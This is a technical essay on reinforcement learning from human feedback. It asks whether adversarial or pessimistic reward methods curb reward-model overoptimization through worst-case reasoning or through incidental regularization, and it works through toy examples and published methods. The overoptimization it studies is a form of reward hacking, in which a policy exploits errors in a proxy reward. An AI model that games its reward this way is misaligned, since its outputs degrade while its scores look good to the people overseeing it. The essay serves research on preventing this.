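# Does Adversarial RLHF Resist Overoptimization Because of Pessimism or Because of Incidental Regularization?

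## Overoptimization, pessimistic training and the competing explanations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect preferences, typically by showing a person two responses to the same prompt and recording which is better, and fit a reward model to these choices. Third, they train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of the responses that scored well. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the version it started from is called the reference policy.

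Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so preference data cannot determine the overall level of the reward.

The usual training objective is:

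maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and it measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. This objective has a known optimum:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

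The best policy reweights the reference policy's probabilities by reward. At β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so even a small error in r can determine what the model writes.

The reward r that training maximizes contains errors because it is a proxy, estimated from limited data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, and response 1 with response 3 once. With probability 0.27, that single comparison favors response 3, and the reward function that best fits the data then puts response 3 infinitely far above response 1. A policy that maximizes this reward chooses response 3, whose true reward is 0.

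Overoptimization, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls, is the general form of this failure. Measuring it takes many quality judgments, and human ones are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human with a larger reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They optimized the policy using only the proxy's scores, and used the larger model's score, the gold reward, only for measurement.

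Gold reward climbed at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted their reinforcement learning runs with the curve d(a − b·log d), which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The constant a hardly changed with the size of the proxy model, so nearly all the benefit of a bigger proxy came through b. (The stand-in always prefers whichever response it scores higher, so this set-up leaves out the inconsistency of real human labellers.)

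### Training against the worst plausible reward

Pessimism means judging a policy by a low estimate of its reward, lower where the data are thinner. In its general form it turns the objective into a max-min problem:

maximize over π, minimize over r in R: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the confidence set, the set of reward functions that remain plausible given the preference data. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar set for preference functions, containing every function whose loss on the data is within a constant c of the lowest achievable loss. Other authors use a soft version, in which any reward function is eligible but is penalized for fitting the data poorly. In both versions, the adversary is the part of training that does the minimizing.

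Some methods solve the problem by alternating between an update that raises the policy's reward and one that lowers the scores of the policy's current outputs while still fitting the data. For certain confidence sets, the inner minimum has a closed form, so a single ordinary training loss can replace the game.

The three-response example shows what the minimum is supposed to do. Only reward differences matter, so response 2's reward can be fixed at zero. If the set allows three nats of extra loss over the whole dataset, response 3's reward can fall almost three points below response 1's, because a single comparison barely constrains that gap. Reversing the gap between responses 1 and 2 would add about 460 nats of loss. The minimum therefore lowers response 3's reward and leaves response 1 with nearly all of its own, so the pessimistic policy picks response 1. The case for pessimism depends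 on the method lowering reward only where evidence is missing.

### What else differs between the two runs

Pessimistic and plain training runs usually differ in more than selectivity, and some of the other differences would reduce overoptimization even without worst-case reasoning. So when a pessimistic run does better, selectivity may not be the reason.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. Its method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to give low scores to the responses it would select from 64 samples, while still fitting the preference data. PPO then trains a policy on the fine-tuned reward model. In the experiment, the task was to summarize posts, and the policy and reward models had about a billion parameters. Another language model judged each summary against a human-written one.

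| Reward used by PPO | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | none | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

Without a penalty, the pessimistic run's win rate was more than 33 points higher than the ordinary run's, but the best pessimistic run beat the ordinary recipe, which includes a penalty, by only 0.6 points. Win rates against human summaries are a rough measure. In direct comparisons with six other policies, the judge preferred the pessimistic policy's summaries between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. The pessimistic policy moved much further from its starting point than the penalized ordinary policy and still performed well, which is hard to explain if the adversary only holds the policy near that point. However, it also moved considerably less than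 the unpenalized ordinary policy, which collapsed. None of the four runs is an ordinary one stopped at a divergence of 114, so they don't show how much of the improvement without a penalty came from the pessimistic reward and how much came from the shorter distance.

There are four incidental ways in which pessimistic training could reduce overoptimization:

- The policy may take smaller effective steps. If the reward model changes after every policy update, one update can partly undo the last, and the policy covers less ground in the same number of steps. Slower movement may help by itself. PPO has a built-in brake on how much the policy changes between updates, and Gao and colleagues observe that this brake appears to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty does, for reasons they do not know.
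- The adversary may shrink all reward differences together. In the optimum above, halving every difference has exactly the effect of doubling β, so the policy ends up closer to the reference policy although nobody raised the penalty.
- The rewards may become noisier. An adversary that learns from small batches of fresh responses can produce scores that jitter from step to step. A jittery score is a worse guide to everything, including the spurious features that a policy would otherwise learn to exploit.
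- The run may simply stop earlier. Adversarial steps cost more, a fixed budget buys fewer of them, and a run that ends before gold reward peaks has had no chance to overoptimize.

All of these are incidental regularization because they restrain the policy without using any information about where the reward model is unreliable. The method determines which of them can operate. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the reward model stays frozen while PPO runs, which rules out a moving target and jitter. Uniform shrinkage is also an unlikely explanation, since it doesn't move the optimum without a KL penalty, but an early stop remains possible.

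A fifth possible cause is neither pessimism nor regularization. Training with an adversary may produce a more accurate reward model, because it exposes the model to responses missing from the original preference data while still fitting the preferences. Accuracy is known to help even without an adversary. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxy models and more preference data both raised gold reward. Zhu and colleagues also treat overoptimization as an estimation problem. They gradually replace the hard labels in the dataset with the reward model's own softer predictions, a little more each epoch, so that one unlucky comparison can no longer drive a score to infinity. The policy then maximizes a single estimate in the ordinary way. Their method is not entirely separate from pessimism, because they took the idea from pessimistic bandit algorithms and the smoothing depends on how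 often the data compare two responses.

### Who claims what

The people who build pessimistic methods mostly credit the pessimism. Gupta and colleagues call the KL penalty "a blunt tool" because it measures how far responses have moved but doesn't account for the reward model's uncertainty about them. A penalty that is too low lets the policy overoptimize, while one that is too high blocks real improvement. They tuned their baselines' penalties for the best evaluation score and report that their own two algorithms still reached higher quality, with no decline during training. Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that a reward that is already pessimistic needs no KL penalty and that adding one excludes good policies far from the reference. Their two runs on the pessimistic reward fit that view (40.8% without the penalty, 36.0% with it), though these are single results for small models on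 one task.

Work on the KL penalty suggests a more deflationary reading. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty's effect on gold reward is "akin to early stopping", and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the converse point that stopping a run at a chosen divergence is a form of KL regularization. Lambert disagrees at least in part, holding that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. If Gao and colleagues are right, early stopping could replace any pessimistic method whose only real effect is to limit optimization.

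Some work suggests that the distinction between pessimism and regularization is partly a matter of wording. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves that a regularized objective equals a max-min problem over perturbed rewards. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an adversarial reward and arrives at a preference loss plus a plain imitation loss. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) claims a similar equivalence for its own regularizer, assuming a linear reward model. These results do not eliminate the attribution question, because each equivalence holds for a particular confidence set, and the set that matches a given penalty need not be the set that the preference data support. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues,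 2026) derives both ideas from one formula but still separates them, using one coefficient for distance from the reference policy and another for robustness to reward uncertainty. It sets the two coefficients equal only for simplicity.

### What depends on the answer

The question matters most obviously because adversarial training is more expensive than a KL penalty. It requires training a second model, often inside the reinforcement learning loop, or adding a fine-tuning stage like the one in PET, with dozens of samples per prompt. A KL penalty adds only one coefficient, and Lambert describes it as the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026. If a well-tuned KL penalty achieves the same result, the money spent on the adversary is wasted.

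Some theory suggests that a KL penalty can make pessimism unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) shows that, with this penalty in the objective, a policy trained on the plain reward estimate needs the same order of data as a pessimistic one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the probabilities of every candidate optimal policy within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's. However, the paper's bound for online learning includes the same factor, which is almost 500 million at β = 0.05. The result is therefore reassuring when the penalty is strong but offers little reassurance when it is weak, which is when overoptimization is worst.

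The explanation also affects how far a developer can safely train. If the gain comes from a reward that is correctly low in poorly covered regions, the developer can relax the penalty, train for longer and keep the improvement. If it comes from small steps or stopping early, a developer who trusts the adversary and so removes the penalty and extends the run would remove the restraint that was preventing the failure. Proxy reward would keep rising in both cases, so the training curve would not reveal the failure.

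## What a worst-case reward changes in the optimal policy

With a KL penalty in the objective, the optimal policy is π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Replacing r with a pessimistic reward r̃ changes this policy in a way we can compute by hand. Step size, score noise and early stopping affect how training approaches the optimum but not where it lies. Comparing the optima under r and r̃ therefore isolates the one remaining form of incidental regularization, the uniform shrinkage of reward differences.

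### When pessimism amounts to a larger β

Suppose the adversary's reward is r̃(x, y) = αr(x, y) + c(x), with α between 0 and 1 and c(x) equal for all responses to a prompt. The optimum becomes:

π* ∝ π_ref · exp((αr + c)/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(r/(β/α))

The factor exp(c/β) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The resulting policy is the optimum for the plain reward with penalty coefficient β/α, which a developer could have set directly.

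Any pessimistic reward r̃ can be split into a shrinkage of the proxy reward r and a remainder. For each prompt, a least-squares fit of r̃ to a straight line in r, weighted by the reference probabilities, gives r̃ = αr + c + e. The line αr + c is the shrinkage, and e is the part that no change of β can reproduce. Often e reorders responses, so a response with a lower proxy reward ends up with a higher pessimistic one. A cap on high rewards, however, compresses the gaps at the top without changing the ranking, apart from ties, and it requires knowing only r. Reordering requires a reason to distrust one response more than another, which r doesn't provide unless the developer treats a high score as suspicious in itself.

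Varying α between prompts is one way to use uncertainty without reordering responses. The policy then moves less on prompts where the reward model is less certain, which a single global β can't reproduce.

### Three responses, one of them overrated

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1. The reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C five points too high.

| | A | B | C |
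|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The reference policy's expected true reward is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. For the plain optimum, the three weights are 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1e³ ≈ 2.009. Dividing by their sum gives B a probability of 0.238 and C a probability of 0.587, so the expected true reward falls to 0.238 − 2 × 0.587 ≈ −0.94. The next table compares this policy with two kinds of correction, one that halves the reward and one that subtracts 4 from only C's reward.

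| Reward used (A, B, C) | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | True reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (0, 1, 3) | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | −0.94 | 0.77 |
| Halved (0, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.389 | 0.321 | 0.290 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| C lowered by 4 (0, 1, −1) | 0.413 | 0.562 | 0.025 | +0.51 | 0.16 |

An experimenter who compared only the plain policy with the one that lowers C would credit the adversary with a gain of 1.45. Halving the reward brings the policy equally close to the reference and delivers 0.67 of that gain without any idea which response is overrated. The other 0.77 comes from placing B above C. (The parts add up to 1.45 before rounding.)

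This division depends on which step is counted first. If the reward that lowers C is used with β ≈ 0.36, the policy moves as far as the plain one did, to a KL divergence of 0.77, and its true reward is 0.88. Counted this way, reordering raised true reward by 1.82 and the shorter distance then lowered it by 0.37. Both accounts are arithmetically correct. Counting shrinkage first shows what a developer without an adversary could have gained by moving the policy less, so it is the right account for deciding whether the adversary was worth using. Counting reordering first shows that once the reward is right, moving less lowers true reward.

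No choice of β lets the plain method improve on the untrained policy, whose true reward is 0.1. Writing u for exp(1/β), the plain method's true reward is (0.3u − 0.2u³)/(0.6 + 0.3u + 0.1u³), which exceeds 0.1 only if 0.27u − 0.21u³ exceeds 0.06. The two sides are equal at u = 1, where the penalty is infinite, and the left side falls as u increases from there. A cap that lowers C until it ties with B does a little better. The true reward can then approach 0.25 as β goes to zero, and no transformation that keeps C at least level with B can beat that.

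The example favors reordering because proxy and true reward are negatively correlated under the reference policy. Even a small first step of optimization lowers true reward, whereas Gao and colleagues saw gold reward climb before it fell. Making C rarer produces the same rise and fall. With reference probabilities of 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01, the plain method's true reward rises from 0.32 to about 0.38, near β = 1.8, and then declines, so a well-chosen β helps. Reordering can also do harm. With the original probabilities, subtracting 4 from B instead of C gives a true reward of −1.53, well below the plain optimum. Whether reordering helps depends on whether the method penalizes the right response, and therefore on where it gets its information.

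### AdvPO and the direction of drift

The method called AdvPO gets this information from the last layer of the reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the score as φᵀe(x, y), where e(x, y) is the vector that the network computes for a prompt and response (the embedding) and φ is a vector of weights. Training on preferences yields an estimate φ̂. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around it:

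‖φ − φ̂‖_M ≤ b, where ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv) and M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

The sum runs over all the chosen and rejected responses in the preference data, and λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible. M is large in directions where many labelled responses have large components, which makes the ellipsoid thin there. The ellipsoid is longer in directions that few labelled responses reach, so the adversary can change the weights more in those directions. The claim that the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid with high probability assumes an infinitely wide network, which is an idealization.

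The objective compares the policy's responses with a set of acceptable reference responses, such as answers that people preferred:

maximize over π, minimize over φ in the ellipsoid: φᵀg − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where g is the policy's mean embedding minus the mean embedding of the reference responses. The inner problem asks for the lowest value of a linear function on an ellipsoid. Setting the gradient of φᵀg + (λ′/2)(‖φ − φ̂‖²_M − b²) to zero gives φ = φ̂ − M⁻¹g/λ′, and φ must lie on the boundary, which fixes λ′ at √(gᵀM⁻¹g)/b. Hence:

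φ* = φ̂ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The worst-case value of φᵀg is φ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). Each response's score falls in proportion to e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g, so a response is penalized for pointing in the same direction as the policy's average drift g, and the penalty is larger if the preference data are sparse in that direction.

The adversary changes the ranking of responses only if M⁻¹g and φ̂ are not parallel. If they are parallel, φ* is a multiple of φ̂, which has the same effect as raising β. This can easily happen. Suppose the reference policy's embeddings follow a normal distribution with covariance S for every prompt, and the reference responses come from the same policy. Then g equals Sφ*/β exactly at the optimum. If the preference data cover the embedding space in the same proportions, so that M is a multiple of S, the solution is φ* = (1 − b/‖φ̂‖_M)φ̂, which is pure shrinkage. AdvPO can improve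 on a larger β only to the extent that the data cover some directions of the policy's variation better than others.

To see the size of the effect, suppose two features vary equally and independently under the reference policy, with φ̂ = (1, 1) and b = 1. If M is 100 for both features, both weights drop to 0.93, and raising β by 8% would have the same effect. If M is 100 for one feature and 1 for the other, the equilibrium weights are 0.95 and 0.15. A response that scores 1.5 on only the thinly covered feature ranks above one that scores 1 on only the well-covered feature under the original weights, but far below it under the new ones.

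Without the reference responses, g would be the policy's whole mean embedding, including whatever all responses have in common. The adversary would then use part of its budget to lower every reward by the same amount, which doesn't change how responses compare. Zhang and colleagues describe the reference responses as a guard against too much pessimism, but one could also say that they keep the adversary from using its budget on this shared reduction.

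M adds up the embeddings of individual responses, but preference data only provide information about differences between the two responses in a pair, and this mismatch matters for reordering. Suppose every labelled response is polite. Politeness then has a large entry in M and looks well covered, even though no comparison has tested how much raters value it. If training later makes the policy more or less polite, AdvPO will rely on the reward model's untested estimate of that value.

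Other methods penalize each response by its own uncertainty, which amounts to letting the adversary choose new weights for every response. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative, because uncertainties that point in opposite directions cancel, and the length of an average vector never exceeds the vectors' average length. However, the proof compares the total size of the penalties at a fixed b. Zhang and colleagues choose b² by validation from 1, 5, 10 and 15, so tuning could offset much of a difference in size. The proof also doesn't establish which penalty better identifies overrated responses.

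Zhang and colleagues note that subtracting from the reward can act like a lower learning rate, so they rescale the corrected reward by a ratio of running means. This restores the original reward differences when the correction is αr with no constant. When there is a constant, matching the means does not match the spreads, so the differences can still end up smaller or larger than they were originally. In their overoptimization tests, β is zero, so shrinkage does not affect the optimum anyway.

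### A reward averaged in the exponent

Hahami and colleagues derive a different closed form, one response at a time. Their reward model outputs a distribution p over possible rewards instead of a single score. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q but pays τ for each nat of divergence between them:

r̃ = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p)

The minimizing Q tilts p toward low rewards, Q* ∝ p · exp(−r/τ). Substituting it back gives what risk theory calls the entropic risk measure:

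r̃ = −τ · log E_p[exp(−r/τ)]

When p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), so r̃ = μ − σ²/(2τ). If τ is very large, the adversary changes almost nothing and r̃ is close to the mean. As τ goes to zero, r̃ falls to the lowest reward that p allows. When p is an ensemble of reward models, these limits are two rules already in use, averaging the members' scores and taking the lowest one. A third common rule, the mean minus some multiple of the variance, is the normal case with a free coefficient in place of 1/(2τ).

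If rewards are normally distributed, a response with a higher mean falls below another when its variance is larger by more than 2τ times the difference between their means. Responses with equal variances keep their order, however large the variances are.

In the earlier example, the same pessimistic rule has different effects depending on the pattern of variances. With τ = 1, variances of 0, 0 and 8 for A, B and C subtract 4 from C's reward and produce the policy worth +0.51. Variances of 0, 1 and 3 halve the rewards from (0, 1, 3) to (0, 0.5, 1.5), which only doubles β and produces the policy worth −0.26. Variance could plausibly rise in proportion to the score, since the highest-scoring responses may also be the least like the training data. Such an uncertainty estimate would look sensible when plotted against the score but would add nothing to a well-tuned KL penalty.

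A worst-case reward can reorder responses more sharply when the ensemble's rewards aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight members of a ten-model ensemble give one response a reward of 3 and two give it −2, while all ten give a second response 1. The first response has a mean of 2, so it wins under averaging. At τ = 1 its entropic reward is −0.42, and it loses for any τ below about 2.6. The variance formula gives it 2 − 2/τ, which is lower than any member's reward once τ is less than 0.5. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the formula as a default because small ensembles estimate the finer shape of a distribution badly.

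Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the variance estimate has a relative standard error of about 71%, so the 4 subtracted from C would have a standard error of about 2.8. Some of the reordering is therefore noise, which would penalize good responses as readily as overrated ones.

Even an accurate variance doesn't justify pessimism by itself. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a policy's expected reward depends on a distribution over reward functions only through its mean. A developer who trusted the distribution and cared about average quality would therefore use μ and ignore σ². Hahami and colleagues show that the same algebra can even favor optimism, because under one Bayesian reading of the problem the sign of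 the variance term flips and uncertainty raises the effective reward. Subtracting the variance improves average quality when the means are too high where the variance is large. C has that kind of error by construction, but whether real reward models have it is an empirical question.

### Is a KL penalty already pessimism?

Brekelmans and colleagues, who proved that regularized training is a max-min problem, also work out what the adversary in that problem may do. Let Δ(y) be the amount that an adversary subtracts from the reward of response y. The objective with penalty β · KL equals the worst case over all subtractions that satisfy:

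E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

The expectation is over responses from the reference policy. For a given policy, the worst Δ is β · log(π/π_ref). At the optimum, this equals r minus a constant, so every response has the same perturbed reward, and shifting probability from one response to another gains nothing. In the example with β = 1, the adversary subtracts 1.77 from C's reward and adds 0.23 to B's and 1.23 to A's, so all three equal 1.23.

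C loses the most because it scores the highest. The adversary would have subtracted the same amount if C had really been worth 3. The set depends on π_ref and β, not on the preference data. The actual error, (0, 0, 5), lies outside the set because the expectation is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1e⁵ ≈ 15.7. Shifting the true reward by a constant can bring the error inside, but the resulting guarantee is never higher than the 0.1 that the reference policy already earns. So the KL penalty is a worst-case method in a precise mathematical sense, but in this case it protects against errors that the reward model doesn't make.

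The entropic reward of Hahami and colleagues also differs from a KL penalty. With normally distributed rewards, the exponent in the optimal policy is μ/β − σ²/(2τβ). Changing β in the plain method can reproduce this exponent only if the variance is a linear function of the mean, as in the halving example.

Tying τ to β, as they do for simplicity, means that an experimenter who varied β to trace out a gold-reward frontier would also change the amount of pessimism at every point. The exponent becomes μ/β − σ²/(2β²), so lowering β from 1 to 0.5 doubles the weight on the mean but quadruples the penalty on the variance.

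*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* makes the most direct claim of equivalence. It proposes penalizing a response's distance from the reference policy's typical responses. The distance is measured in a compressed feature space that the reward model learns, and scaled by how much the reference policy's responses vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The proof starts much as AdvPO does, with a linear reward and an ellipsoid of plausible weights. It then assumes that every labelled response is drawn independently from the reference policy and that the features average zero. Under these assumptions, the matrix that describes how well the data cover each direction is about twice the one that describes the reference policy's variation, so the distance also measures how poorly the data cover a response.

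The later steps are looser. The proof replaces the minimum of an average with the average of separate minima and writes an equals sign between them. In general the second is lower, for the same reason that AdvPO is less conservative than penalties on individual responses, so the result matches a harsher kind of pessimism than the one it started from. The proof also treats the two responses in a pair as independent, although they answer the same prompt and share whatever features the prompt determines. It adds the reference policy's mean to the penalty only at the end. (That changes nothing if the features do average zero.)

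The result still identifies when the distinction between pessimism and regularization nearly disappears. If preference labellers saw only responses from the reference policy, distance from that policy is a fair measure of missing data, so a regularizer based on it provides information about uncertainty. This particular penalty can also change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, since they may lie at different distances from the reference policy.

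The paper's experiments don't meet the condition, though. Its reference models were trained on ShareGPT conversations, while its reward models were trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues describe as pairs of answers generated by an unknown large language model. The penalty may well work in these experiments, but the proof doesn't apply to them.

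Some adversaries only regularize. Wang and colleagues analyze an adversary that can change the rewards for a prompt by a total absolute amount of δ, divided among the responses in any way. The worst-case value of a policy is then its expected proxy reward minus δ times the probability of its most likely response. All responses are equally open to attack, so the only defense is to spread probability across them, and the optimal policy never gives a higher-scoring response less probability than a lower-scoring one. For the proxy rewards (0, 1, 3) without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all probability on C when δ is below 2, splits it evenly between B and C when δ is between 2 and 4, and becomes uniform above that. The true rewards of these three policies are −2, −0.5 and −0.33, respectively.

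Their remedy is to minimize worst-case regret, the gap between a policy and the best one for the same perturbed reward. The adversary then adds δ to the reward of the single response with the highest proxy reward minus δ times its current probability. The resulting policy still hedges, but it doesn't discard the proxy's ranking as quickly. On their benchmark, the regret version peaked at a gold reward of 1.43, against 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case-value version. The regret version also treats every response as equally uncertain, so its gain can't come from information about where the reward model is unreliable.

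### Chi-squared penalties

The choice of divergence affects how well distance from the reference policy indicates a lack of labelled data. The chi-squared divergence sums (π − π_ref)²/π_ref over responses. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million under the reference policy to one in ten. The KL divergence is then about 1.06 nats, which is modest for RLHF, while the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. If the labelled responses came from the reference policy, almost none of them resembled this one, and only the chi-squared penalty is large enough to reflect that.

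If the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the proxy can overstate a policy's true value by at most ε · √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Subtracting that amount from the proxy's estimate gives the lower bound on true value that pessimism requires. No bound in terms of ε and the KL divergence alone is as tight, because the KL divergence can be small even when a policy makes a rare response vastly more likely.

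*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) builds an algorithm called χPO on this kind of penalty and argues that the penalty itself implements pessimism. It proves guarantees for χPO that require the data to cover only the policy χPO is compared against. It also proves that this much coverage is not enough for general preferences, where no single reward function need explain people's choices.

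The analysis by Brekelmans and colleagues covers a family of divergences that includes this one. With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the optimum is:

π* = π_ref · max(0, 1 + (r − m)/β)

where m is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows linearly with reward where the KL penalty makes it grow exponentially, so a large error in r does less damage. In the example with β = 1, the policy becomes (0.24, 0.42, 0.34), with a true reward of −0.26 at a KL divergence of 0.34. The KL-penalized optimum at that same divergence has a true reward of −0.49. A better penalty has therefore improved the gold-reward frontier with no adversary, no ensemble and no reordering.

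It still can't put B above C, since π*/π_ref never falls as r rises, and no value of β lifts the true reward above 0.1. The reference policy produces C one time in ten, so preference data sampled from it would have included C often, and a five-point error would probably not have survived. Such an error suggests that the data came from some other source or that the labellers shared a mistake. If the data came from another source, an adversary that accounts for their coverage can find C, while a penalty on distance from the reference cannot. If the labellers shared a mistake, neither can find C, because it appears well covered by both measures.

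## How adversarial training can restrain a policy without worst-case reasoning

Most RLHF runs stop long before the policy reaches the optimum of its objective, so two runs with the same optimum can end with very different policies. An adversary affects how the policy changes during training as well as where the optimum lies. How much its incidental effects restrain the policy depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

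### Smaller steps

For one prompt, the policy gradient is:

g = E[(r(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y|x)]

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of response y fastest, and b is a baseline, often the prompt's mean reward. Only differences from the baseline matter, so a prompt whose responses all score about the same contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Halving every difference halves the gradient, so without a KL penalty, and with small plain gradient steps, the policy follows the same path at half the speed.

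Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a low spread of rewards slows training however accurate the reward model is. Let V be the variance of the reward across the initial policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The time that training needs to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), and the bound holds for gold reward as well as proxy reward. An adversary that cuts every difference to a tenth cuts V to a hundredth, which raises the bound by a factor of 4.6. (Without a KL penalty the actual slowdown would be tenfold. The bound is looser because it covers every way in which the variance could be low.)

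Razin and colleagues multiplied the gold reward model's scores by 0.001 on half the training prompts, which left its ranking of responses to each prompt perfect. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters still gained gold reward more slowly from this model than from less accurate proxies, the best of which ranked only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Multiplying every score by 0.001 would have had no such effect, because the researchers rescaled all the reward models to the same overall spread. Training slowed because the scaling was uneven, so half the prompts contributed almost nothing to the gradient. A pessimistic method that shrinks rewards much more on some prompts than on others would slow training in the same way.

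Adam, the optimizer they used and the standard choice for language models, offsets some of this shrinkage because it divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. A constant factor on the whole gradient therefore cancels. If the shrinkage grows during training, it cancels only partly, because with common default settings the average takes on the order of a thousand steps to catch up.

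Adam can't cancel a change in the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, and algorithms differ in where they put the penalty. In PPO-based RLHF, as He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, describe it, the penalty sits inside the reward for each token:

rᵢ = r(x, y) − β · log(π(yᵢ|x, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π_ref(yᵢ|x, y₍<ᵢ₎))

If the adversary multiplies r by α and nothing rescales the penalty, the penalty's relative weight rises by 1/α.

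Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) behaves differently. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts their rewards R into advantages:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

In the standard GRPO objective, which *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) writes out, the KL penalty is a separate term from the reward. GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the spread of its rewards plus a small constant ε, so multiplying all rewards by α changes nothing when ε is zero, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out. With ε = 0.0001, the spread would have to fall to about 0.001 before the advantages shrank by a tenth. Because each prompt has its own divisor, an α that varies between prompts cancels too. GRPO therefore removes both the incidental effect of smaller rewards and a legitimate form of pessimism, in which the policy moves less on prompts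 where the reward model is uncertain.

Small changes to the recipe bring the effect back. A variant called Dr.GRPO, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) contrasts with the original, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most one half, so removing the divisor at least halves the reward term relative to a β tuned with the divisor in place. Shrinkage also matters if an algorithm includes the KL penalty in the reward before normalizing, because it changes the ratio of reward to penalty. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives that normalizing the two together also multiplies the KL gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt. The factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05.

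PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the direction its advantage favors, its gradient becomes zero. This limit doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that a smooth per-token penalty must be weighted by the size of the advantage to be independent of reward scale in the same way. If the plain run reaches the clipping limit in most updates, moderately shrinking the reward may hardly slow it.

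Smaller policy updates could also improve the result, rather than just delay it. He et al. applied part of PPO's penalty to distance from the current policy instead of the reference policy, and their method used no uncertainty estimates. The resulting policy beat the initial one in 88.4% of comparisons scored by a judge model, versus 80.9% for ordinary PPO.

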